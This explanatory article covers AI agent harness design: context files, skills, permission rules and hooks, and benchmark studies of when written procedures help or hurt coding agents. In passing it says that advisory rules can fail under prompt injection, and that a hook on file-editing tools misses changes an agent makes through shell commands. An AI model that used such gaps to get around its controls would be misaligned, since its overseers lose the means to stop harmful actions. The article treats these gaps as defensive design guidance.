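# Agent harness design: when to give AI agents step-by-step instructions and when to give them tools and limits

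## What an agent harness contains and what its designer must decide

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool is an operation the model can call, such as running a shell command or querying a database. The harness is everything in the agent apart from the model: the instructions, the tools, the memory, the limits on what the model may do, and the code that connects them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, are harnesses in this sense.

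Most people who build agents can change only the harness, not the model. Much of designing a harness is deciding how much to prescribe. A designer can write out the steps of a task in order, or can supply good tools, rule out dangerous actions and let the model decide how to do the task.

The first approach is older. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes how MetaGPT, a 2023 system, gave different agents the jobs of product manager, architect and engineer so that the work followed the procedures of a human software company. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the skill, a package of instructions that an agent opens when a task seems to call for it. The phrase "harness engineering" entered circulation only in February 2026. According to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), nobody at a software retreat early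 that year had heard of it, but the retreat's second meeting, in July, devoted a whole session to it. By mid-2026, Anthropic warned in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that skills written for earlier models were "often too prescriptive" for the new one.

### One task through the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small request through Codex: a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex adds this request to a much longer text, the context, which is all the text the model can see at a given step. The context opens with standing instructions and definitions of the available tools: a shell, a tool for updating a plan, web search, and whatever else the user has connected. Next is a description of the sandbox, the restricted area in which shell commands run, including which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission.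 The user's own instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, come after that, followed by the working directory and finally the request.

The model can reply with a message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the request and the output to the end of the context, and sends the whole text back to the model, which can now use the README and request another call. This repeats until the model replies with a plain message, in this case that it has added a diagram of the client and the server. Control then returns to the user. When Bolin's user complains that something is missing from the diagram, a new turn begins with everything from the first one still in the context.

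Codex sends the entire conversation with each model call because it doesn't rely on state stored between calls. Apart from its training, the model's only source of information about the project is what the harness sends. The space for this text is limited, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds its result. Once the text passes a set length, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version that represents it.

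In this loop, the model only outputs requests for actions, and the harness's code receives each request before anything runs. A designer who needs to stop an action reliably therefore has to block it in that code.

The basic loop doesn't test whether the diagram is correct. The turn ends when the model stops calling tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but verification happens only if the model initiates it or someone has built it in.

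### The parts of a harness

Anthropic, in its glossary for Claude Code, counts three things as the harness of a coding agent: its tools, the management of its context, and the environment in which its commands run. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter test with four conditions. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; it must give the model tools for perceiving and changing its environment; it must manage what enters and leaves the context; and it must include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A system that passes the first three and relies on written instructions for the fourth is, in Macedo's classification, a demo. The wider usage, in which everything except the model counts, suits a designer better, since someone still has to decide what goes into a harness that enforces nothing. Macedo's fourth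 condition does pick out a difference that matters a great deal in practice, though. (In benchmark papers "harness" often means something else again, the program that runs an agent against test tasks and scores it.)

Harnesses differ enormously in size. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python, which cover a loop, a single tool (the shell), a prompt template, and limits on cost and number of steps. Codex has roughly 1.1 million lines of Rust. By spring 2026, their makers had published scores of at least 74% for mini-SWE-agent and 69.1% for Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. The scores come from different models and dates, so they cannot rank the two harnesses, but they suggest that a capable model can finish a coding task with a very small harness.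 Barbaste and colleagues report that most of the code in the large harnesses serves other purposes, such as safety, extensions and the user interface.

The vendors' designs have also grown alike. Nine of the eleven harnesses read skills in Anthropic's format, and Codex has taken over Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks word for word. Claude Code's parts are therefore a fair guide to the others:

| Part | What it is | When it reaches the model |
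|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | With every request |
| Context file (`CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`) | Standing instructions for one code repository | At the start of a session, and again after compaction |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, often with scripts, around a file named `SKILL.md` | Name and description at the start, the body only on use |
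| Tool | An operation the model can call | Name or full definition before use, result after each call |
| Memory | Notes the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index at the start |
| Compaction | A summary of the earlier conversation | When the context nears its limit |
| Permission rule | A setting that allows a tool call, refuses it or puts it to the user | Only through its effect on the call |
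| Hook | Code that runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call or after a file edit | Usually never, unless it blocks something or returns text |

The last column matters because an instruction's location affects how much context it uses and whether it survives a long session. A context file takes up room in every session, even when it is irrelevant to the task, while the body of a skill takes up none until the agent opens it. Loading detail only when it is needed is called progressive disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the harness rereads the main context file after compaction, but it restores skills only up to a shared budget and drops the oldest first. An instruction that the user typed into the conversation three hours earlier may be lost.

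### An invented example: a checklist for database changes

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to change the structure of its order database. The shop, its agent and the checklist below are all invented. Developers usually make such changes through migrations, small scripts that each alter the structure a little, for instance by adding a column to a table, and that the database applies in sequence. An engineer at the shop wrote a skill for an older model, one that tended to skip tests and lose its place in long tasks. The skill consists of ten steps:

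1. Read the whole of `schema.sql` before doing anything else.
2. Write a numbered plan and wait for a person to approve it.
3. Create one new file in `db/migrations`. Never edit an existing migration.
4. Add every new column as nullable, with no default value.
5. Write a rollback script that reverses the change exactly.
6. Run the migration on the local test database.
7. Run the full test suite. If a test fails, fix the cause and return to step 6.
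8. Back up the staging database, then run the migration there.
9. Start the application on staging and confirm that the orders page loads.
10. Never run a migration on the production database. Hand it to the engineer on call.

A nullable column can be left empty. Staging is a copy of the system for testing changes, and production is the live system that customers use.

### Goals, facts, procedures, limits and checks

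A harness can contain five kinds of content, and the shop's checklist mixes four of them. Most of the checklist is procedure, meaning instructions about which steps to take and in what order. Step 3 also contains the fact that migrations are stored in `db/migrations`. The two sentences that begin with "never" are limits, and steps 7 and 9 contain checks, which test the result of the work.

The engineer never states the goal of a database change. For example, the goal might be to record a delivery date for each order without losing data from existing orders or closing the shop. An agent could complete all ten steps and still fail to meet one of these requirements.

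Goals, procedures, limits and facts leave the model different amounts of freedom. A goal with a check specifies the result the agent must reach but leaves the method open. A procedure specifies the steps. It can supply knowledge the model lacks, but it also relies on its author's guess about which situations will come up. A limit rules out some actions and doesn't affect how the agent chooses among the rest. Facts mostly save the agent from having to find things out or guess.

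In *Steering Claude Code*, Anthropic recommends a separate place for each kind of content. Facts the agent should always have available, such as build commands and directory layout, belong in the context file, while deployment routines and release checklists belong in skills. Anthropic recommends hooks and permissions for things that must never happen. It also recommends attaching some instructions to particular files, so that they load only when the agent touches those files. One of its examples is the rule that migrations are append-only, which is the second half of the shop's step 3. The Claude Code glossary recommends giving the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite or a screenshot comparison, and letting it work until the result passes, because otherwise only the agent itself decides whether it is finished.

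A real instruction can fit more than one of these categories. "Run `npm test` before committing", an example from Anthropic's documentation, names a command (a fact), requires a test (a check) and specifies when to run it (a procedure). The shop's step 4 is even harder to classify. The engineer's reason for it was that on older versions of the PostgreSQL database, adding a column with a default value rewrote the whole table and held up orders in the meantime. The checklist omits this reason, so an agent that reads it cannot tell whether the rule applies to the database the shop runs today.

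### Advice and enforcement

All text in the harness is advice, which the model usually follows but is not forced to. Codex labels each piece of the context with a role, and Bolin says the model should give the most weight to system messages, then to the developer's, then to the user's. Even an instruction with more weight is not guaranteed to be followed. Anthropic describes its own context files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions.

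Step 10 bans running migrations in production. If the ban is written as a line in a skill, it will hold most of the time. According to *Steering Claude Code*, such a line can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or under a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in a file the agent reads. That is not reliable enough for an action that could destroy the shop's order records.

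Enforcement moves the rule into software. The simplest kind is a permission rule, which Claude Code checks before it carries out a tool call. It checks rules that refuse the call first, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match. A hook can do more because it is a program. To enforce the second half of step 3, the shop could register a script that runs before every file edit. Claude Code passes the script the tool's name and arguments. If the path belongs to an existing migration, the script writes a reason and exits with code 2. Claude Code then cancels the edit and gives the reason to the model, which can create a new file instead. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, suggests blocking `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and all its data, in the same way.

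The model cannot persuade such a script to make an exception, but the script protects only against what it examines. Anthropic points out in its guide to hooks that a hook on the file-editing tools will miss changes the agent makes through shell commands. Some hooks have a second model make the decision, so they depend on a model's judgement again. One of the filters that determine when a hook runs is only best-effort, so Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for actions that must always be blocked. Codex has a similar gap because its sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools from outside servers, which have to supply their own protection.

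The five kinds of content differ in how easily a harness can enforce them instead of only advising the model. Limits are the natural candidates for enforcement. Checks come close behind, since a hook can run the test suite after every edit whether or not the model requests it. A procedure becomes binding when a programmer writes the sequence as ordinary code and calls the model only at certain points. Agentless, a system for fixing bugs, works this way. It locates the fault, repairs it and validates the repair in a fixed order, and Barbaste and colleagues cite its results as competitive with those of agents in a loop on a smaller version of SWE-bench. By Macedo's test, a fixed pipeline like this is no longer an agent. Goals and facts can only be advice. Software can check whether the agent reached a goal, but it cannot make the model understand one.

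### Where skills end and tools begin

A designer's options range from checklists to tools and guardrails (limits on what the agent may do), and a skill can fall almost anywhere in that range. A skill can contain "instructions, knowledge, or a workflow", according to Anthropic's glossary, and its folder may also hold scripts.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more formally, as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, given the agent's observations and goal. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to a call on another skill. T determines when the skill has finished. R is the interface, a name with parameters and return values, through which an agent or another program calls the skill. A tool, by contrast, is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside. The definition allows π to be prose,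 executable code, a trained controller or a mixture.

Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill is also narrower than Anthropic's format in that it excludes text with neither a condition for use nor a stopping point. Claude Code will load any `SKILL.md` file, even one that contains only background knowledge.

The shop's engineer could have written at least three different skills for the same job. One is the ten-step checklist. Another might be a page of facts about which tables are large, which services read from them, and which version of the database the shop runs. A third might contain a script that applies a migration to a fresh copy of the order data and reports any rows that changed, with two sentences on how to call it. All three would be folders with a `SKILL.md` file, and they would count as the same treatment in an experiment that compared agents "with skills" and "without skills".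 Only the checklist specifies what the agent should do next. The third skill is effectively a tool, and the model still decides when to run the script and what to do about the result.

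## When a written procedure helps an agent

The shop's engineer wrote ten steps, assuming they would help an agent do better. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption for skills in general by giving agents the same tasks with and without skills and counting how often the agents succeeded.

### The SkillsBench experiment

The tasks came from 105 outside contributors, who submitted 322 candidates in fields from healthcare to software engineering. Each task that Li and colleagues kept has a human-written instruction, data files, one or more skills, and a test script that checks whether the agent passed. The skills had to apply to a class of problems, and the instruction never specified which to use.

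Li and colleagues tested agents under three conditions. With no skill, an agent received only the task instruction. With curated skills, it also received the skills folder that came with the task. In the self-written condition, instead of the folder, it received a prompt to write down the relevant procedure before starting. The study collected 7,308 valid runs from seven pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with four Claude models, Gemini CLI with two Gemini models, and Codex with GPT-5.2. Only five pairings ran the self-written condition, because Gemini CLI did not support it.

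Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, and all seven pairings improved. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. On 16 tasks, the agents did worse with skills than without, for reasons covered in the next section. Skills that the agents wrote themselves did not raise the pass rate.

The February paper's abstract lists 86 tasks, but its results cover 84. A later revision by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaces both figures with 87, regroups the tasks into eight fields and tests 18 pairings, most of them in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

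| | February 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks evaluated | 84 | 87 |
| Pairings of harness and model | 7 | 18 |
| Pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Pass rate with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain (computed before rounding) | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Gain in software engineering | 4.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Tasks that got worse | 16 | 13 |
| Largest loss on one task | 39.3 points | 7.4 points |
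| Self-written skills against no skill | −1.3 points on average | −8.1 to −11.5 points |

The average gain barely changed, although the models were newer and the set of tasks was different. The figures for individual fields changed a lot, and healthcare is no longer a separate field. Jiang and colleagues had already warned in their survey of skills that differences between fields might come from how contributors built the tasks, how strict the tests were and how well the skills were written. The ranking of the fields is more reliable than the figures. Software engineering and mathematics, which appear constantly in models' training data, gained the least in both versions.

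Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the skills used up:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

It averages 25.5%, so skills turned about a quarter of the failures into passes.

That figure is for good skills on tasks that need them. The maintainers rejected any task that an agent could solve without guidance, and any task on which skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale, with a mean score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. A typical skill on a typical task would probably add less. The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from extra context of any kind.

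### Skill length and model size

The longest skills helped least. In the revised version, Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by the total length of their skills. The quarter with the shortest skills gained 19.0 points, and the next quarter gained 21.5. Tasks with longer skills gained 14.5, and the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. The number of skills also mattered. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1.

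These comparisons are between different tasks. Nobody shortened a long skill and reran the same task, so the longest skills may look weak only because they belong to tasks that are hard to help with. The order of the shorter groups also changed between the two versions. The longest skills had weak results in both versions, and in February they even lowered scores by 2.9 points, but this finding comes from a handful of tasks.

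A smaller model with skills can outperform a larger one without them. In the February version, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.0% without skills and 27.7% with them, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without skills and 45.3% with the same skills. Models also seem to need some minimum ability to benefit much from skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the revised version, gained only 4.1 points.

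### When the agent has to find the skill itself

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that SkillsBench results are too favourable because a suitable skill is always available. Its example is a task that asks for the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and supply code for counting the flood days, which together come close to a solution. SkillsBench screens its skills for signs of leaked answers, such as task-specific filenames, constants and commands, but a skill can pass that screen and still fit one task far better than anything an agent would find in a public collection.

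Liu and colleagues therefore gathered 34,198 public skills and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under progressively harder conditions. The table shows pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and for Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, in its own harness.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
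| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills it found in a collection that included the curated ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills it found in a collection without the curated ones | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain shrank from 20 points to 3. Much of the loss occurred before Claude had to search for skills. When it could already see the curated skills, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distractors appeared beside them. Searching added more errors, since the best search method returned about two-thirds of the right skills in its top five results. In the hardest condition, Qwen and Kimi K2.5, the third model in the study, both did slightly worse than with no skills.

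An agent can recover some of this by adapting the skills it finds. Liu and colleagues had the agent read the task and the five skills, attempt a solution, judge the attempt without access to the real tests, and then write a new set of skills from the useful parts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%. Using the skills as found gave 61.4%, so about half of the gain depended on the rewriting. But the agent that rewrote its skills had also practised on the task, and the main results include no agent that practised without skills, so it is unclear how much of the last four points came from the skills themselves.

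Rewriting the skills helped only when the search had found something relevant. On SkillsBench, it raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. With those skills removed, the pass rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies the knowledge already in the skills but does not add knowledge they lack.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, got a different result when they enlarged the agent's library from 5 skills to 100. The share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the pass rate stayed roughly level, at 36.4% with the small library and 39.3% with the large one. Related skills may be nearly as useful as the right one, or the skills may have done little in either case. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford, should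 help distinguish these explanations. It compares no skill, a hand-picked skill and an installed library on the same research tasks, with and without memory of earlier work. The paper describes the design but does not yet report results.

### Why skills work

Jiang, Huang and colleagues also studied how a skill changes an agent's behaviour. They took tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected five earlier runs of each. They turned those runs into either a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done or a skill, which gave general steps drawn from the same runs. Agents then attempted the same tasks with the record, the skill or neither.

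One of the tasks was to speed up a slow web shop without breaking it. Its checkout page needs the user's details, a configuration file and the user's profile, and it can request the profile only once it has the user's details. The agent without help produced a checkout that answered in 7 milliseconds, which the test flagged as bypassing the outside service. The agent with the record of earlier runs requested the user's details and the configuration together, then waited for both before requesting the profile. Its checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The agent with the skill followed its advice to start each request as soon as the information it depends on arrives. Its checkout took about 711 milliseconds, and the agent passed every test.

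Jiang, Huang and colleagues classified such cases using 528 matched sets of three runs, one for each condition. A language model read the task, the skill, and the beginning and end of each run, then assigned one of five labels for how the skill had worked. It assigned "procedural anchor" in 65.7% of cases, meaning that the skill had given the agent a usable procedure, an order, a checklist, a sequence of tools or a plan for checking the result. It assigned "knowledge injection" in 4.5%, meaning that the skill had supplied concrete knowledge the agent lacked. The other three labels covered warnings about pitfalls, skills that had no real effect, and skills that did harm.

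The failures that became rarer fit this account. Problems with setting up the environment fell from 5.3% of runs without a skill to 0.2% with one, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills seem to prevent mistakes in the routine parts of a job but help much less when the agent has misunderstood the problem.

The 65.7% figure is tentative because nobody checked all 528 sets by hand. A person did check the vocabulary of behaviours used in the analysis, and agreed with the language model on 95.8% of the 238 sample labels behind it. The figure also measures how agents used the skills, not how many tasks they passed because of them. Agents passed 61.9% of the time with skills and 59.1% without help, a difference of 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +8.0). Skills had a clearer advantage, 6.1 points, over the record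 of earlier runs. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since the 528 sets cover the same 88 tasks six times and appear to reuse the same unaided run each time.

The finding is in tension with the common advice to keep the facts in a skill and drop the steps. Anthropic's warning about overly prescriptive skills suggests something similar to that advice. If skills work mostly by steadying the agent, dropping the steps removes the part that helps.

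The study's design may explain much of the conflict. The prompt that produced the skills asked for numbered steps and forbade task-specific data, so the skills contained few facts. The agents had also solved every selected task at least once, so the study excluded tasks that are impossible without some fact the agent lacks. SkillsBench includes such tasks, and facts mattered a great deal in them. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found skills that named the right data source and its quirks, the exact file format that the tests required, or a property that any correct answer must have. Several also contained a working script with well-chosen default settings.

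The label "procedural anchor" is also broad enough to include plans for checking the result, which a designer could keep while deleting the other steps. The models in this part of the study, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the one Anthropic was writing about. The study is good evidence that steps helped those models repeat work they could already sometimes do, but it provides little evidence about whether a newer model needs the same steps.

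### Skills that agents write for themselves

A model that can follow a procedure may not be able to write a useful one. In the February version of SkillsBench, skills that models wrote for themselves raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.4 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 5.6, and the average result was slightly worse than with no skill. The revised version used a stricter test, in which one session wrote the skills using Anthropic's skill for creating skills, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with them. All three pairings scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill.

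Not all of that loss reflects bad advice. Li and colleagues read through a dozen of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs and found that in ten of them the agent never opened the skills at all. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, the writing sometimes used up the effort that the task needed. But some skills were confidently wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned 3D object, the agent's skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and built in a conversion. The agents that used it submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, whereas the curated skill warned against exactly that assumption. (The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example shows how an agent inherits an assumption better than it shows a clear error.)

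Later methods do better by giving the writer information from outside the model's memory. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a task's instruction and working environment. It searches documentation, code repositories and the web for relevant knowledge, and separately for facts that can serve as checks, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. The agent drafts one to four skills. A separate session turns the checking facts into tests, and the agent attempts the task using its draft. If a test fails, the system decides whether the skill has a bug or lacks knowledge. It searches again if knowledge is missing, then revises the skill, for at most three rounds. The real tests stay hidden until the end.

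Claude Opus 4.6 passed 25.5% of SkillsBench tasks with no skill, 23.9% with skills it wrote in one go, 43.6% with OpenSkill and 44.5% with human-written skills. GPT-5.2 passed 25.0%, 32.2%, 42.1% and 44.8% in the same four conditions. Skills written in one go helped GPT-5.2 here but hurt it in Li and colleagues' February experiment, so self-written skills fail less consistently than that experiment alone suggests.

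OpenSkill nearly tied with human authors, but the comparison favours it somewhat because it writes a new skill for each task and practises on that task, while the human authors had to write for a whole class of problems. The tests it writes for itself are also a rough guide, since only 57% of the tasks that passed them scored above zero on the hidden tests. In manufacturing, no automated method passed any task with Claude, while human-written skills reached 46.7%.

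Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on SocialMaze, a social reasoning benchmark. Skills written with neither the search nor the tests scored 74.5%, well below the same model's 81.6% with no skill. Adding only the search raised the score to 80.6%, adding only the tests raised it to 80.8%, and the full system reached 82.7%. Using ten rounds of revision instead of three lowered the score to 78.0%, probably because the skills began to fit the system's own tests too closely.

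Past runs can serve the same purpose as a search. In the study by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, Codex passed 59.4% of its Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs unaided. Skills distilled from five successful runs raised that to 75.5%, and skills distilled from five failed runs lowered it to 51.6%. A model can therefore write useful skills if it works from reliable material and someone or something checks the result. Asking it to write skills from its existing knowledge alone usually helps little and can build its mistakes into the instructions.

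### Tasks that favour a written procedure

The case for a written procedure is strongest when the work follows conventions the model has rarely seen. One SkillsBench task asks for an analysis of the quarterly filings in which American investment managers list their holdings. Without a skill, no agent completed it. With a skill that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with the next, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. In the shop's case, the model can write a PostgreSQL migration without a procedure, but someone has to write down the shop's rule that every production change goes to the engineer on call.

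Steps also make sense when their order matters and the agent could easily get it wrong. The checkout page is a mild example, since a poor order only made it slow. For the shop, backing up the staging database after the migration would defeat the purpose of the backup. But whether the agent reads `schema.sql` first or third probably makes no difference, and numbering that step would make its order seem important.

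In some tasks, the obvious method is known to produce a result that looks right but is wrong. In a SkillsBench task about scheduling work in a factory, agents without a skill drew up schedules that ignored the hours when machines were down for maintenance, and none passed. A skill that explained how to include those hours in the calculation raised the pass rate to 55.6%. The shop's step 4, which rules out default values, is meant to prevent this kind of error.

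Finally, a procedure helps when the same job comes up often with small variations. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, Gemini CLI passed 50.0% of its runs unaided and 79.2% with skills distilled from five successful runs of the same task. With a short plan based only on the task's instruction, it passed 47.7%. The general-purpose skills that Liu and colleagues' agents found for unfamiliar tasks raised Claude's score by only 3 points and did not help the other two models. If the shop changes its database every week, its engineer can base a skill on past migrations and use it for many future ones, which justifies the work of writing and testing it. For a change that will happen once, putting what the agent needs to know in the request is usually quicker.

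## How a written procedure makes an agent worse

On some SkillsBench tasks, agents did worse with carefully chosen skills than with none. A skill's advice can be good in general but wrong for the task at hand. In the clearest cases, its instructions rule out the action the task needs, a problem called over-constraint. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 307 cases in which an agent with a skill failed a task or used far more resources than necessary, and looked for the cause of each.

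### Tracing a failure to a skill

A failed run with a skill loaded doesn't show that the skill caused the failure, because the agent might have failed anyway. Dong and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs that differed only in the skill, with the same task, model (Claude Opus 4.6), harness (OpenCode), files and tests. If the examined run failed and the comparison run passed, they treated the skill as a possible cause of the failure. If both passed, they compared time and tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. They flagged the examined run as possibly inefficient if it used more of both and more than twice as much of at least one.

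The tasks came from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of 490 tasks in code repositories. The benchmarks' own skills produced few failures to study, so the team added up to five similar skills per task from two public skill-sharing sites. The agent could still decide whether to load a skill. These runs produced 665 candidate cases. The team discarded duplicates, cases with thin evidence and cases where the test was probably at fault, then read the remaining runs and agreed on one cause for each.

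| Outcome | Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Task failed (125) | Did a required element wrongly | 46 |
| | Left out a required element | 36 |
| | Put the work in the wrong place | 24 |
| | Tested in a different environment from the evaluator's | 8 |
| | Relied on a dependency that did not work | 5 |
| | Ran out of budget on a heavy workflow | 4 |
| | Applied the skill to the wrong kind of task | 2 |
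| Task passed at much higher cost (182) | Tested and debugged too much | 67 |
| | Carried a long skill text through every model call | 43 |
| | Built the result in an unnecessarily heavy way | 30 |
| | Repaired or configured a fragile dependency | 22 |
| | Explored too much before starting | 17 |
| | Loaded extra reference material | 3 |

In 87 of the 125 failures, the comparison run used a different skill rather than no skill. Those cases show that one skill did worse than another, but the agent might have failed without either. In 69 of these 87 cases, a required element was done wrongly or left out, or the workflow was too heavy to finish. These faults explain only 17 of the other 38 failures, which were on tasks the agent had passed with no skill. The remaining 21 involved the wrong place, the wrong environment or the wrong kind of task. The paper's main finding, that most failures are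 faults in carrying out the task, therefore depends heavily on comparisons between skills.

Assigning a single cause to a failure or cost increase in a long run also takes judgement. The team built an automatic classifier on GPT-5.5, and its labels matched their broad category for 93.6% of the failures and 79.7% of the cost increases. The classifier used the team's own definitions, so the agreement shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't show that the causes are right.

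### Descriptions that match the wrong task

If the shop's engineer had described the checklist as "for any change to the order database", an agent might also open it when asked to correct one customer's address. Correcting an address changes the data but not the database's structure, so it needs no migration, rollback script or full test run.

According to *SkillAxe* (2026), skills commonly cause harm by activating outside their intended scope, but Dong and colleagues found only two such failures in 125. Their search admitted only skills that resembled a suitable one, and the agent could decline to load them, so badly mismatched skills had little chance to do damage. One of the two failures occurred in a maintenance task on LangChain, a library for applications that use language models. A skill for building application backends led the agent to treat the task as outside its scope, and the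 agent then left out example files that the task required.

Vague descriptions are common. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scanned 138,133 public skill files and found that 52.3% lacked guidance on when to use them. When *SkillSeam* (2026) replaced concrete yes-or-no triggers with bland descriptions, conflicts over which skill to load rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30. Agents loaded almost four times as much skill text, but accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, so the main harm was higher cost. In a separate test, adding notes on what each skill was *not* for lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 85.7%.

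A skill's description stays in the agent's context throughout, so it may affect the agent even if the agent never opens the skill. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran agents on office tasks with no skills and with three different skill libraries. One task asked for a moving average of a customs-duty rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct 37.708% without skills, but 38.757% with each of the three libraries, without opening a skill in any of those runs. Tank and Nama link the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the descriptions, but they inferred this from the runs and did not test it by removing the words. They also report that descriptions helped more often than they harmed, though they ran each condition only once, so some of the apparent gains could be luck.

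### Assumptions and examples that do not fit

A procedure is written with assumptions about the environment where the agent will use it. One task in Dong and colleagues' collection asked for a new module inside the repository of openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The repository held an old version of the library, which no longer loaded because Python had moved something it imported. The agent with the skill decided that this version was incompatible and installed a newer copy. It then moved to another folder and removed the repository from Python's search path. Its module worked when tested with the newer copy, but failed when the evaluator's tests imported it from the repository. The agent in the comparison run corrected the outdated import and left the rest of the environment alone.

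The agent's work was wrong only because it didn't fit where someone would use it. The same is true of the 24 cases of misplaced files. In one, the task named a folder for new LangChain components, and the agent wrote plausible components but put them somewhere else. Dong and colleagues found that agents in these cases often followed the usual repository layout instead of the path in the task.

Examples can do similar damage by narrowing what the agent tries. Another task asked for a demonstration program that looks up relevant documents before answering questions. It had to include settings for the size and overlap of the text chunks, the number of chunks to retrieve, and the model. The skill's example showed all of these except the model. The agent copied the example's settings and left out the model setting, so the test for it failed. In a spreadsheet task that asked for a country's net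 exports as a percentage of GDP, the agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was a hundred times too small. The comparison run used the same formula but included the multiplication.

Tank and Nama found that an agent can apply the right method to the wrong input. In one example, the agent had to find the difference between United States public-works spending in 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars. Without skills, it read 549 and 407 from the tables and answered 142. With a library that included a skill for navigating such documents, it read 949 for 1934 and answered 542. It subtracted correctly both times. Tank and Nama attributed 59 of the 81 failures that appeared with skills on these document questions to following a procedure in place of a correct reading of the source, though one author assigned all the labels.

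Skills that an agent derives from its own past work are especially likely to make it worse. According to *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), a skill that summarises a whole earlier task stays specific to that task and can mislead the agent on the next one. Skills transferred better when agents wrote one for each subtask.

### Procedures that use up effort

Excessive testing was the largest single cause of higher cost in Dong and colleagues' collection. Agents reran tests, rebuilt projects and worked through checklists after the main work was finished. The shop's step 7 encourages this by requiring the full test suite after any change, however small, and sending the agent back to step 6 after every failure, even one unrelated to the database.

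These figures make checks look more wasteful than they are. A pair counted as a cost increase only if both runs passed, so the comparison excluded any check that saved an agent from failure. Heavy procedures led to outright failure in only four cases, although the number would probably rise under a tight time limit.

A skill may also replace useful work. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested whether agents learn from puzzles whose rules recur. Each puzzle is a grid with a hidden rule, and the agent must work out the rule from examples. Each of the 25 rules appears eight times, always with a new grid, so 175 of the 200 puzzles use a rule that has appeared before. An agent gets one penalty point for each example it requests and each wrong answer, or the maximum of 16 if it never solves the puzzle. Anything the harness saves from one puzzle is available in later ones.

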